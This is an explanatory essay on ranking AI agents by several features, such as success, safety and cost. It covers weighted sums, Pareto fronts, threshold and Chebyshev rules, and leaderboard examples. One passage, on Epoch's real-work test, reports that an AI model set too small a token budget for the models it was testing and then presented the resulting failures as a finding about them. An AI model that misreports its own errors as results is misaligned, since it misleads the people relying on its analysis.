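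They also acknowledge that their main assumption, that one number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, "is of course not the case". For example, Claude models did better than the fitted curve predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. In Epoch's benchmark data, the second-largest pattern of variation, after general capability, separates Claude models from others. Epoch's researchers nicknamed this pattern "Claudiness", and an index with a single dimension can't represent it.

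The choice of benchmarks can decide which model comes first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On a version restricted to software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Someone choosing a coding agent by the overall index would therefore pick the model that scores lower on software engineering. Astra's two-point overall lead is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for leading models of 2024 and 2025 were about three to five points wide. By October 2026, Astra was tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.1 was tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

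### Do aggregate scores predict performance in use?

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff tested six models in October 2026 on 11 tasks from their own work, which included designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. The score is the percentage of items met on the rubric that would apply to a human employee, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were close on the index, also did equally well in this test, both averaging 65%.

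65% is still a failure by Epoch's standard. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would reject or revise every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and then treated the failures as a finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests those two newer models and four others on Epoch's work. None met the employee standard, not even the two that top the index. Changing the benchmark weights could reorder these models, but no order would show a buyer that the top-ranked model still needs a person to check and fix its work.

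The October round has only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. That is too few to tell close models apart, because one task going from complete failure to complete success moves the average by nine points. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 professional domains, but call it bad at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect frontier models to matter less. Leaving out a field gives it a weight of zero, and such choices can change the winner even when small adjustments to the remaining weights would not.

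Competitions offer another check, because organisers can rank entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial equipment maintenance. Among 20 entries in the planning track, the public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69. Among 13 in the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, but the interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 is too wide to show whether the two rankings tend to agree. Even in the planning track, the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many were tied until they were scored on the hidden tasks. Patel and colleagues conclude that leaderboards should rank agents by how well their standing carries over to new tasks, but acknowledge that there is too little evidence to confirm their case.

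These results support using an aggregate score to separate strong agents from weak ones, but they give much less reason to trust it when choosing between two agents ranked next to each other at the top.

### Features that do not follow capability

None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks is a safety test, so their common factor reflects capability. Whether safety shares that factor depends on what the safety test measures. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) correlated a range of safety benchmarks with general capability across many language models. Scores on some tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness rose closely with capability, so these tests add little to a capability score. Scores on tests of whether a model lacks knowledge useful for making weapons fell as capability rose, because more capable models know more of everything, so these tests count against more capable models.

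An equal-weight score can also give a safety feature much less influence than its weight suggests if that feature is unrelated to capability. Suppose a score gives a weight of 0.1 to each of nine capability features, which correlate with one another at 0.7, and to one safety feature, which correlates with none of them. Because the capability features tend to rise and fall together, their part of the score has a variance of 0.594, while safety's part has a variance of 0.01. Safety therefore has 10% of the weight but accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the score between agents.

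In this case the exact weights matter a lot. If the evaluator raises the weight on safety to 0.5 and divides the rest among the nine other features, the new score correlates with the old one at 0.74. If safety had been a tenth capability feature with the same correlation of 0.7, the two scores would have correlated at 0.97 after the same change.

Cost is similar, because better results often cost more. Patel and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to look up technical knowledge. A single search gave 50–68% accuracy in 9 to 20 seconds. Repeated searches reached about 90%, but took around two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. Neither method is better on both accuracy and cost, so their ranking depends on the weight given to cost.

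### Varying the weights

An evaluator can check whether the weights matter for a particular choice without estimating any correlations. They set the lowest and highest weight they could defend for each feature, recompute the scores across that range, and see whether the top agent changes. They only need to test the combinations of lowest and highest weights, because the difference between two agents' scores is a linear function of the weights. If the leader is ahead of a rival at all of those combinations, it is also ahead at any weights in between.

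If the weight on success for the four imaginary agents is between 0.6 and 0.8, A ranks first at both ends of the range, so further argument about the weight wouldn't change the winner. If the range is 0.4 to 0.8, C wins at the low end, with 0.62 to A's 0.48. The two tie at a weight of exactly 0.5, so the evaluator only has to decide whether one unit of success is worth more or less than one unit of safety.

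It helps to repeat the exercise with the scores moved within their margins of error, and with each feature dropped in turn. A two-point lead on an index with intervals several points wide may disappear when the scores move, and a lead that depends on one benchmark will disappear when that benchmark is dropped. Varying the weights will never bring agent B to the top. Even a stable leader leads only on the listed features, and training agents on the score can break the correlations that made the lead stable.

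## Which good agents can a weighted sum never select?

An agent on the Pareto front is supported if some choice of non-negative weights ranks it first, alone or tied, and unsupported otherwise. Of the four imaginary agents in the first table, A and C are supported and B is unsupported.

### Supporting lines

Let w be the weight on task success and 1 − w the weight on safety. The scores are then:

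A: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

B: 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5

C: 0.2w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.7w

The scores of A and C always add up to 1.1, so the higher one is at least 0.55. B always scores 0.5.

The same result appears on a plot where each agent is a point, with success on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. All profiles with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. As the line moves away from the origin, the last agent it touches is the winner. The line in that final position is called a supporting line, which touches at least one agent and has none beyond it. With most of the weight on success, the supporting line is steep and touches A. With most of the weight on safety, it is shallow and touches C. With equal weights, it touches both. B lies in the dent between them, so any such line through B has A or C beyond it.

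To win, B would have to move beyond the line joining A and C, on which success and safety add up to 1.1. With 0.54 on both features, B would still never come first. With 0.56 on both, it would come first only if the weight on success were between about 0.486 and 0.514, so even a supported agent can be easy to miss.

People sometimes have good reasons to want an unsupported option. In another mining example from Roijers and colleagues, the owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. The owner may prefer the site with both because different clients want different minerals. But if that site yields too little, no pair of prices makes it the most profitable.

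### Positive weights never select a dominated agent

Although a weighted sum can pass over good agents, it does not pick dominated ones if every weight is positive. Suppose that agent X comes first and that agent Y dominates it. The difference between their scores is

w₁(y₁ − x₁) + w₂(y₂ − x₂) + … + wₖ(yₖ − xₖ)

Y is at least as good as X on every feature, so no term is negative, and at least one term is positive. Y therefore scores higher than X, which contradicts the assumption that X comes first. The argument works for any number of features and any set of agents.

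If any weight is zero, the guarantee is weaker. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that no agent can then beat the winner on every feature, but one may still dominate it. An example in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes options with values of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). They tie if all the weight is on the first feature, even though the second option is better on the other. Similarly, a ranking that ignores cost can put a needlessly expensive agent in joint first place.

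### What changes if agents can act at random

Suppose an operator tosses a coin to decide whether A or C handles each request. The average profile is (0.55, 0.55), which dominates B. Changing the odds gives the other points on the line between A and C, so mixtures fill the dent in the front. B is no longer on the front, and every agent that remains on it is supported.

The same happens in a standard Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts over many steps. The model has finitely many states and actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. As in the proof by Skalse and Abate, each policy has a list of how often it takes each action in each state, and its expected returns are linear functions of that list. The lists for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Its corners belong to deterministic policies,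 which always take the same action in the same state. Because the returns are linear in the lists, the achievable score profiles also form a convex polytope.

Grand-Clément then uses linear programming to prove that positive weights can reach the whole front. Take any profile R on the front, and look for the highest plain sum of features among achievable profiles that are at least as good as R on every feature. Nothing dominates R, so R is the only candidate and must be the answer. By a standard result called duality, one can drop the requirement on each feature i if one adds a suitable bonus λᵢ, zero or more, for every unit of that feature. R therefore also maximises

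(1 + λ₁)x₁ + (1 + λ₂)x₂ + … + (1 + λₖ)xₖ

over all achievable profiles, and every weight in this sum is positive.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the Pareto front for agents judged by their long-run average cost per step. Each edge of the front joins two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. An agent can reach any point on an edge by choosing at random in that state and acting deterministically everywhere else.

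### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee does not hold for a fixed list of finished agents, such as a leaderboard from which a buyer will choose one to deploy. It also fails if agents must be deterministic, as Qiu and colleagues show with an example.

However, a deterministic agent with a memory can sometimes get the benefit of mixing by alternating between actions. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. Among agents that always repeat one action, the one that earns (1, 1) is on the front but unsupported. With a discount factor γ, it gets 1/(1 − γ) on each feature. An agent that alternates between the other two actions gets 3/(1 − γ²) and 3γ/(1 − γ²), both larger whenever γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, it gets (15.8, 14.2) instead of (10, 10).

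The theorem also assumes that all the features come from the same environment. An evaluator might instead want one agent to do well in two environments where the same actions have different effects, and count the return in each as a feature. In Grand-Clément's example, always taking action 1 earns (1, 0), while taking action 1 and then action 2 earns (1, 2). An agent must remember which step it is on to follow the better plan. If agents may use their full history, non-negative weights still reach the whole front, but finding the best agent for given weights is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general problem.

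Ties cause a more practical difficulty. If the operator can mix A and C, all the mixtures score 0.55 at equal weights. At any other weights, A or C alone beats every mixture. A developer who wants the balanced profile (0.55, 0.55) cannot find weights that make it the only winner, and a training program that maximises the score may return A instead. Qiu and colleagues make this point with a pair of options nearly identical to A and C. They prefer Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores an agent by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal profile and so can make any given mixture the only winner.

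### Is a mixture of A and C an acceptable substitute for B?

The even mixture is better than B on both averages. If the features are shares of runs, 55% of the mixture's runs succeed and 55% are safe, compared with 50% each for B. An operator running a large batch of small tasks whose results add up may have no reason to want B.

Sometimes choosing at random is objectionable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medicine, where it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by coin toss. The patient would receive one treatment or the other, not the average of the two.

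The mixture can also produce fewer runs that are both successful and safe than B does, which the two averages don't show. Only 20% of A's runs are safe and only 20% of C's succeed, so at most 20% of the mixture's runs can be both, however the coin is weighted. For B the figure could be as high as 50%. If success and safety are independent within each agent, it is 25% for B and 18% for A, C and any mixture of them.

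The evaluator can add this share as a third feature, as suggested earlier for agents E and F. If success and safety are independent, B then comes first when the new feature has more than about 42% of the weight and the other two split the rest equally. So an agent that is unsupported on one list of features may be supported on a longer one. Before giving up on weighted sums, an evaluator who keeps wanting an unsupported agent should ask what they like about it and whether they have measured that.

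### Utility of averages and average utility

Whether mixing helps also depends on when the evaluator applies their preferences. Let x be the score profile of a single run and u a utility function that turns a profile into one number. The evaluator can average the runs first and then apply u, or apply u to each run and then average:

utility of average returns = u(E[x])

average utility of each run's return = E[u(x)]

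Researchers call these scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. They are equal if u is a weighted sum but can differ greatly for other functions.

Suppose that a run is a day's work, that the agents produce the profiles in the table every day, and that the evaluator values a day by the lower of its two features. B is then worth 0.5, whether the evaluator takes the utility of the average profile or the average of the daily utilities. If the operator tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and C, the average profile is (0.55, 0.55), which has a utility of 0.55. But the lower feature is 0.2 every day, so the average utility is 0.2. If the operator instead tosses the coin for each of many requests, every day's profile is close to (0.55, 0.55) and both methods give about 0.55. The mixture can therefore replace B for this evaluator if the coin tosses average out within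 a day, but not if they average out only over a year.

Agents with identical average totals can differ in average utility, as E and F do. In another example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent has already collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and its next action can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). Suppose the two histories are equally likely and utility is again the lower total. An agent that adds (0, 5) to (5, 0) and (4, 4) to (3, 3) finishes with (5, 5) or (7, 7), for an average utility of 6. An agent that does the opposite finishes with (9, 4) or (3, 8), for an average utility of 3.5. Both agents have average totals of (6, 6). The better agent has to remember what it has already collected, which a policy based only on the current state can't do.

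An evaluator who cares about the utility of averages may need an agent that randomizes among policies. Luo and Pappas show that if utility rises with every feature, the best choice is a mixture of at most k deterministic policies, where k is the number of features. This is because the best choice lies on a face of the polytope. Such a face has at most k − 1 dimensions, so any point on it is a mixture of at most k of its corners.

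An evaluator who cares about the average utility of runs never gains by mixing, since average utility is a run score. If B has the highest average utility, B is the right choice even if a mixture dominates it on average success and safety.

### Evenly spaced weights

Developers who don't know what trade-off they want often train one agent for each of several weightings and compare the results. This can give a poor picture of the choices even when every agent on the front is supported, because evenly spaced weights don't generally produce evenly spaced points on the front. Das and Dennis (1997) examined the method's weaknesses in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. In further work, they developed an alternative that turns evenly spaced settings into evenly spaced points.

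Suppose a developer can build an agent with any success rate x from 0 to 1, and its safety is 1 − x². This front has no dents. With weight w on success, the score wx + (1 − w)(1 − x²) is highest at x = w/(2(1 − w)) until w reaches 2/3, and at x = 1 from then on. If the developer tries eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the step from 0 to 0.1 raises the best agent's success rate only from 0 to 0.06, while the step from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it from 0.50 to 0.75. All four weights from 0.7 upwards select the same agent, with perfect success and no safety, so a weight of 0.7 on success doesn't mean "70% of the way towards success".

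### How much is lost in practice?

*On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) says that unsupported options typically outnumber supported ones in problems with discrete choices, such as which items to pack or which worker gets which job. Even so, Sayın (2024) found in *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set* that the supported options usually represent the whole front well in two standard families of such problems.

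A common measure of how well a set of agents covers the front is its hypervolume, which is measured from a reference point with a poor profile, such as (0, 0). Each agent covers the rectangle between the reference point and its own profile, which contains the profiles it matches or beats. The hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once, or a volume when there are more than two features. A, B and C together have a hypervolume of 0.41, and A and C alone have 0.32, so leaving out B loses 0.09, or 22% of the total.

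Real losses can be much smaller. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems in which different language models fill different roles, such as planning a task and carrying it out. The features are result quality and cost per query. On each of eight benchmarks, which have between 23 and 1,681 ways of assigning models to roles, the supported assignments alone have over 99.9% of the front's hypervolume. On two benchmarks, every assignment on the front is supported.

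On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Xie and colleagues tested all 100 ways to assign ten models to two roles. Fifteen assignments are on the Pareto front, but a weighted sum can select only six of them. Leaving out the other nine loses just 0.00066 of hypervolume.

Both findings can be true because hypervolume measures area, not the number of agents. Suppose two neighbouring supported agents differ by a on one feature and by b on the other. Any unsupported agents between them lie in the triangle below the line that joins them. However many there are, they can add at most the area of that triangle, ab/2, to the hypervolume. This limit is large for A and C, which differ by 0.7 on each feature, but tiny if neighbouring agents are close together or differ a lot on one feature and hardly at all on the other.

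A difference that accounts for little area can still matter to a buyer. For example, a strip 0.07 long and 0.009 wide has an area of only about 0.0006. The HotpotQA assignment furthest from the supported ones is 0.0716 away, with both features on scales from 0 to 1. If that difference were entirely in quality, it would be about seven percentage points. The cost scale also makes differences between cheap assignments look small. Two assignments that cost 0.1% and 1% as much as the most expensive one are less than 0.01 apart, although the second costs ten times as much as the first. The 99.9% figure shows that the supported assignments cover the front's area well, but not that they include the best one for every buyer.

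*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested weighted sums in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) on two small grid worlds. In one, a submarine searches for treasure and loses 1 point for every step, and deeper treasures are worth more. The Pareto front has ten solutions and bends inwards. Eleven weightings found only the two solutions at its ends, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. A method that tracks many trade-offs at once found nine.

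Those two solutions still had a hypervolume of 777.66, or 97% of the front's 801.84, measured from a reference point with a treasure value of 0 and a total penalty of 50. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties can never add up to more than 10. Moving the reference point to a penalty of 10 removes about 744 from both hypervolumes, all of it from penalties that no solution can reach. The two solutions then have about 33 out of 57, or 58%.

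In the other grid world, an agent collects three kinds of shapes. Shah and Jeewa report that 64 weightings produced only 14 different solutions, though their results table gives 12. This is weak evidence that weighted sums missed good agents, because nobody knows the true front for this task. Repeats are normal even when no good agent is missed, since one agent can be best over a wide range of weights, as A is whenever the weight on success is above 0.5. Chebyshev scalarisation, which can reach unsupported solutions in principle, found fewer solutions than weighted sums here and had a lower hypervolume.

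A developer can also use weights to search for agents without using them for the final selection. Xie and colleagues' search method decides which assignments to test partly by weighing quality against cost, but then recommends every assignment that no other appears to dominate. On HotpotQA, with 30% of the budget needed to test everything, it found 74% of the front on average, although only 40% of the front is supported. About 99% of its recommendations were on the front.

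## What do Pareto comparisons, thresholds and other rules offer, and what do they cost?

An evaluator who wants agent B, or who cannot defend any particular weights, can use a different rule. Several simple rules select B, but most still need a judgement from the evaluator, such as a minimum level of safety, and each has a typical way of going wrong.

### Other rules applied to the four agents

The most cautious option is to report the Pareto front without combining the features. For the four imaginary agents, the report would list A, B and C and leave out D. This needs no weights or common scale, because dominance compares success only with success and safety only with safety. But a buyer still needs another way to choose which agent on the front to deploy.

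Chebyshev scalarisation does produce a single number. The evaluator names an ideal profile z, and an agent's score is its largest weighted shortfall from that ideal:

T = the largest of w₁(z₁ − x₁), w₂(z₂ − x₂), …, wₖ(zₖ − xₖ)

The agent with the smallest T ranks first. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, A falls short by 0.1 on success and 0.8 on safety, so its T is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. T is 0.25 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.30 for D. B ranks first whenever the weight on success is between about 0.38 and 0.62.

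Chebyshev scalarisation can select any agent on the front, provided that the ideal is better than that agent on every feature. Setting each weight proportional to 1/(zᵢ − xᵢ) selects agent x, because it makes all of x's weighted shortfalls equal. A rival with the same or a smaller T would then have to be at least as close to the ideal as x on every feature. Because x is on the front, no agent dominates it, so any such rival must have the same profile as x.

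One weakness is that an agent can tie with another that dominates it. At equal weights, agents with profiles of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7) both have a T of 0.25. Adding a small multiple of the weighted sum of shortfalls breaks such ties. A more serious problem is that if the evaluator takes the ideal from the best values among the available agents, adding an agent can reverse the ranking of two others. For the four agents that ideal is (0.9, 0.9), and at weights of 0.52 and 0.48, A ranks above C. Adding a nearly useless agent with a profile of (0.1, 1.0) moves the ideal to (0.9, 1.0), and C overtakes A. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the ideal in advance.

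Maximin scores each agent by its worst feature. It gives the same order as Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights and an ideal of 1 on every feature, so B comes first with 0.5, then D with 0.4, then A and C with 0.2 each. The rule makes sense if an agent is only as useful as its weakest point. But it ignores everything else, so an agent with 0.51 on both success and safety beats one with 0.50 on success and 0.99 on safety.

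A threshold rule sets a minimum for some features and maximises another among the agents that qualify:

maximise x₁, subject to x₂ ≥ t

If the evaluator requires a safety of at least 0.5, B and C qualify, and B wins because its success rate is higher. B wins for any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.5. A lower threshold selects A, a higher one selects C, and above 0.9 no agent qualifies. This rule can also select any agent on the Pareto front if the thresholds on all features but one equal that agent's own values, because any qualifying rival with a higher value on the remaining feature would dominate it. The rule's characteristic fault is that it can reject an agent for a tiny shortfall. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent with a success rate of 0.95 and a safety of 0.49 would lose to B.

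Lexicographic order uses a second feature only to break ties on the first. It ranks the agents A, B, D, C if success comes first and C, B, D, A if safety comes first, so it never selects B. A lead of 0.001 on the first feature outweighs any difference on the second, and since measured values rarely tie exactly, the second feature rarely affects the ranking. One variant ignores differences in safety above a threshold, so all agents above it tie on safety. With a threshold of 0.5, B and C tie and B wins on success. No agent reaches a threshold of 0.95, so a strict threshold would reject all four, while this variant selects C, the safest.

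| Rule | Setting | Result | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | None | A, B and C, without an order | None |
| Chebyshev | Ideal (1, 1), equal weights | B, D, then A and C tied | B |
| Maximin | None | B, D, then A and C tied | B |
| Threshold | Safety at least 0.5, then success | B, C; A and D rejected | B |
| Lexicographic | Success, then safety | A, B, D, C | A |
| Lexicographic | Safety, then success | C, B, D, A | C |

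### Leaderboards that report the front

Several agent leaderboards now plot performance against cost and mark the agents on the Pareto front. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the front for accuracy and cost. The most expensive run was on the front for only one of the nine benchmarks.

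High-ranked agents can be very poor value. On Princeton University's public leaderboard, *HAL*, two agents share the top accuracy of 9.2% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but one cost $1.74 to run and the other $111.11. The third-placed agent scored 7.7% and cost $625.13. These models date from 2025, and the HAL team has paused adding new ones while it works on measuring reliability.

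Kapoor and colleagues draw the leaderboard's fronts assuming that users can mix agents at random. Their plots therefore leave out unsupported agents such as B, which might suit a buyer who can deploy only one agent.

Costs also change faster than agents do. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. When they compared agents by tokens used rather than dollars spent, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the Pareto front for three of eight benchmarks instead of one. A published front should therefore include its date and the prices used to calculate it.

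Arena (2026), a platform that compares models on real users' tasks, lists nine of 49 models on its Pareto front for 13 August 2026. The second-ranked model, Claude Fable 5 at its high setting, is not on the front because Claude Opus 5 at its high setting improved results more (12.19% versus 12.01%) at a lower median cost per task ($1.78 versus $2.18).

The same thing happens on Game Arena, where models play each other at chess, poker, bargaining and seven other games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 39 models from 147,015 matches using Elo, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The table gives the six models on the Pareto front and the three other models in the top five. The paper adjusts the costs so that each game counts equally.

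| Model | Rank by Elo | Elo | Cost per turn | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 424.1 | 27.74¢ | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 361.1 | 7.24¢ | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 356.1 | 13.17¢ | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 313.3 | 14.21¢ | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 283.6 | 24.82¢ | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 278.4 | 2.40¢ | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14 | 210.6 | 1.04¢ | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 30 | 119.2 | 0.23¢ | Yes |
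| GPT-6 Luna | 39 | 77.8 | 0.13¢ | Yes |

Gemini 4 Argon is both stronger and cheaper than the models in third, fourth and fifth place, so it dominates them. GPT-6 Luna has the lowest rating of all 39 models but is still on the Pareto front, because no other model is as cheap. A ranking by Elo alone doesn't show that Argon dominates those three models or that Luna is on the front.

The Pareto front also stays the same whether cost is in cents or on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. But the choice of scale affects which models a weighted sum can select. With cost in cents, each of the six models would score highest under some weights, while with the logarithm of cost, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra would not score highest under any.

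### Why the front grows with the number of features

A Pareto front is useful only if it rules out a good share of the agents, and with many features it may rule out very few. To see why, suppose there are n agents, the features are independent, and no two agents tie.

With two features, sort the agents from best to worst on the first. The agent in position k is on the front only if it beats all k − 1 agents above it on the second feature. Each of these k agents is equally likely to be the best on that feature, so the chance is 1/k. The expected size of the front is therefore the harmonic number

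E(n, 2) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is about 4.3 for 39 agents. With d features, the agent in position k has to be on the front that the first k agents form on the other d − 1 features. That front has an expected size of E(k, d − 1), so the agent's chance of being on it is E(k, d − 1)/k. Adding up these chances gives

E(n, d) = E(1, d − 1)/1 + E(2, d − 1)/2 + … + E(n, d − 1)/n

| Independent features | Expected front among 39 agents |
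|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 23.3 |
| 10 | 37.8 |

With ten independent features, the front would rule out about one of the 39 agents. *Maxima in hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and Hwang, 2005) traces this problem to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel and approximates the expected size of the front as (log n)^(d−1)/(d − 1)! for d features and a large number of agents, n. The approximation is far too low for a leaderboard of ordinary size. For 39 agents and five features, it gives 7.5 instead of 23.3.

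Real features are rarely independent. Stronger models usually cost more, which makes a front of performance and cost larger. Game Arena's front has six members, compared with 4.3 expected if the features were independent, and Arena's has nine, compared with 4.5. Different kinds of skill tend to rise together, so a front that compares them is smaller.

*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) studied human preferences using records in which people compared two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. It treated each kind of request, such as coding or creative writing, as a separate feature.

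| Data | Models | Features | Models on the front | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 35 | 5 | 3 | 21.5 |
| Web search | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| Questions about images | 12 | 8 | 3 | 11.6 |

Even on skills, though, one odd weakness in a strong model can add many others to the Pareto front. Gemini 4 Carbon, the strongest model overall on Game Arena, comes last in one of the ten games. If each game were a separate feature, Carbon would not dominate any other model.

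### Noise

Measurement error tends to put agents on the Pareto front that don't belong there. Suppose X is slightly better than Y on every feature, and a test ranks them correctly on each feature with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With two features, Y appears dominated 81% of the time. With ten, this falls to 35%, and in most of the other cases Y seems to have a distinctive strength.

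Noise can also wrongly exclude an agent from the Pareto front. Gemini 4 Argon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by only five Elo points, which gives it an expected win rate of 50.7% in games between them, and the 95% intervals for their ratings overlap. If Fable is actually stronger, it belongs on the front despite its higher cost. GPT-5.5 is 77 points behind Argon and costs over three times as much, so excluding it is much less likely to be a mistake.

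Shan and colleagues designed a method that finds the front with a stated level of confidence. At each step, the program picks a model and a feature and draws a random opponent, and a person chooses which of the two answers they prefer. A model's share of wins estimates its average win rate on that feature. Once there is enough evidence to tell whether a model is on the front, the program stops collecting results for it and concentrates on the models still undecided. It drops a model only if another is strictly better on every feature, so a tie on one feature is enough to keep a model in.

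The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of models and the number of features, and halving the gap between the models roughly quadruples it. Shan and colleagues tested the method by drawing repeatedly from existing records. For the 35 chat models, it needed about 87 million draws to reach 95% confidence, while a version that sampled all models equally needed 1.4 billion. The log held only 73,135 records. Both versions found the right front in all 100 trials, which suggests that the stopping rule is stricter than necessary. Still, organisers of a real arena of that size could not have certified its front to this standard.

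### Choosing from a front

Game Arena's Pareto front still leaves a buyer six models to choose from. One way to decide is to compare how many Elo points each step up adds per extra cent. Moving from GPT-6.1 Sol to Gemini 4 Argon adds about 17 points for each extra cent per turn, and moving from Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon adds about 3. A buyer who wants at least 10 points per extra cent should choose Argon, and one with a limit of 5¢ per turn should choose Sol.

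The first buyer has stated a weight and the second a threshold, so both still had to make a judgement. The front showed them the available trade-offs, and different buyers can use the same front to reach different decisions. A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, makes a similar point about training, arguing that any rule that turns a profile into a number amounts to a single objective with a more complicated formula. But keeping the profile lets people inspect it and change the rule later.

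### Should safety be a threshold or a weight?

A weight works well for harms that are small, frequent and can be compensated. If an agent sometimes issues refunds a day late, the operator can put a price on each delay and subtract it from the value of the agent's work. When no amount of success would make up for a harm, or a law or contract sets a minimum, a threshold is a better fit.

The choice is harder when one safety measure mixes both kinds of harm. Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance, the share of tasks in which an agent breaks none of a set of rules, such as a ban on exposing personal data. This measure reflects how often violations happen but not how bad they are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety depends on both, and that most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. Accuracy scores also leave out severity. Kapoor and colleagues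 observe that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

Suppose agent G breaks a rule in 5% of its tasks and each violation costs $10, for an average harm of $0.50 per task. Agent H breaks a rule in only 1% of its tasks, but one in ten of those violations costs $100,000, for an average harm of about $100 per task. A threshold of 98% compliance accepts H and rejects G.

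If the operator can absorb a loss of $100,000, a weight on expected cost ranks the two agents correctly. If one such loss would ruin the operator, severe violations need a separate threshold, though minor ones can still be weighted. Both methods depend on knowing how often severe violations occur, which is hard to measure because they are rare. H has a 61% chance of committing no severe violations in a 500-task test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks with no severe violations.

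Some rules fall between a constant weight and a threshold, penalising losses more and more steeply but without a jump. One such rule adds up ln(1 + x) for each gain and 1 − e⁻ˣ for each loss, where x is the feature's value minus a reference level, so it is negative for a loss. With a reference level of 0.5 on both features, B scores 0, A and C score −0.01, and D scores −0.21. B wins narrowly and D comes last, whereas maximin ranks D above A and C.

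Smith and colleagues report that an agent solved a toy problem faster with a flexible trade-off of this general kind than with a safety threshold, though one such problem is weak evidence about larger agents. They also warn that an agent with many objectives and a very cautious rule might never act, because every option is bad in some respect. They suggest that this could be a good time to ask a person.

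### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers' policies on catastrophic risk use thresholds, usually for dangerous capabilities, that call for stronger safeguards when reached. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework. One threshold in the current version (3.4, effective 8 July 2026) concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

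*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied it. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a safety document dated the day before, said that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But the case shows that deciding whether a threshold has been met can require a lot of judgement.

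Under a weighted sum, a model's usefulness in medicine or coding could offset its usefulness to someone planning a cyberattack. A published threshold prevents this. It also commits the company before anyone there knows which product the threshold will delay, and gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

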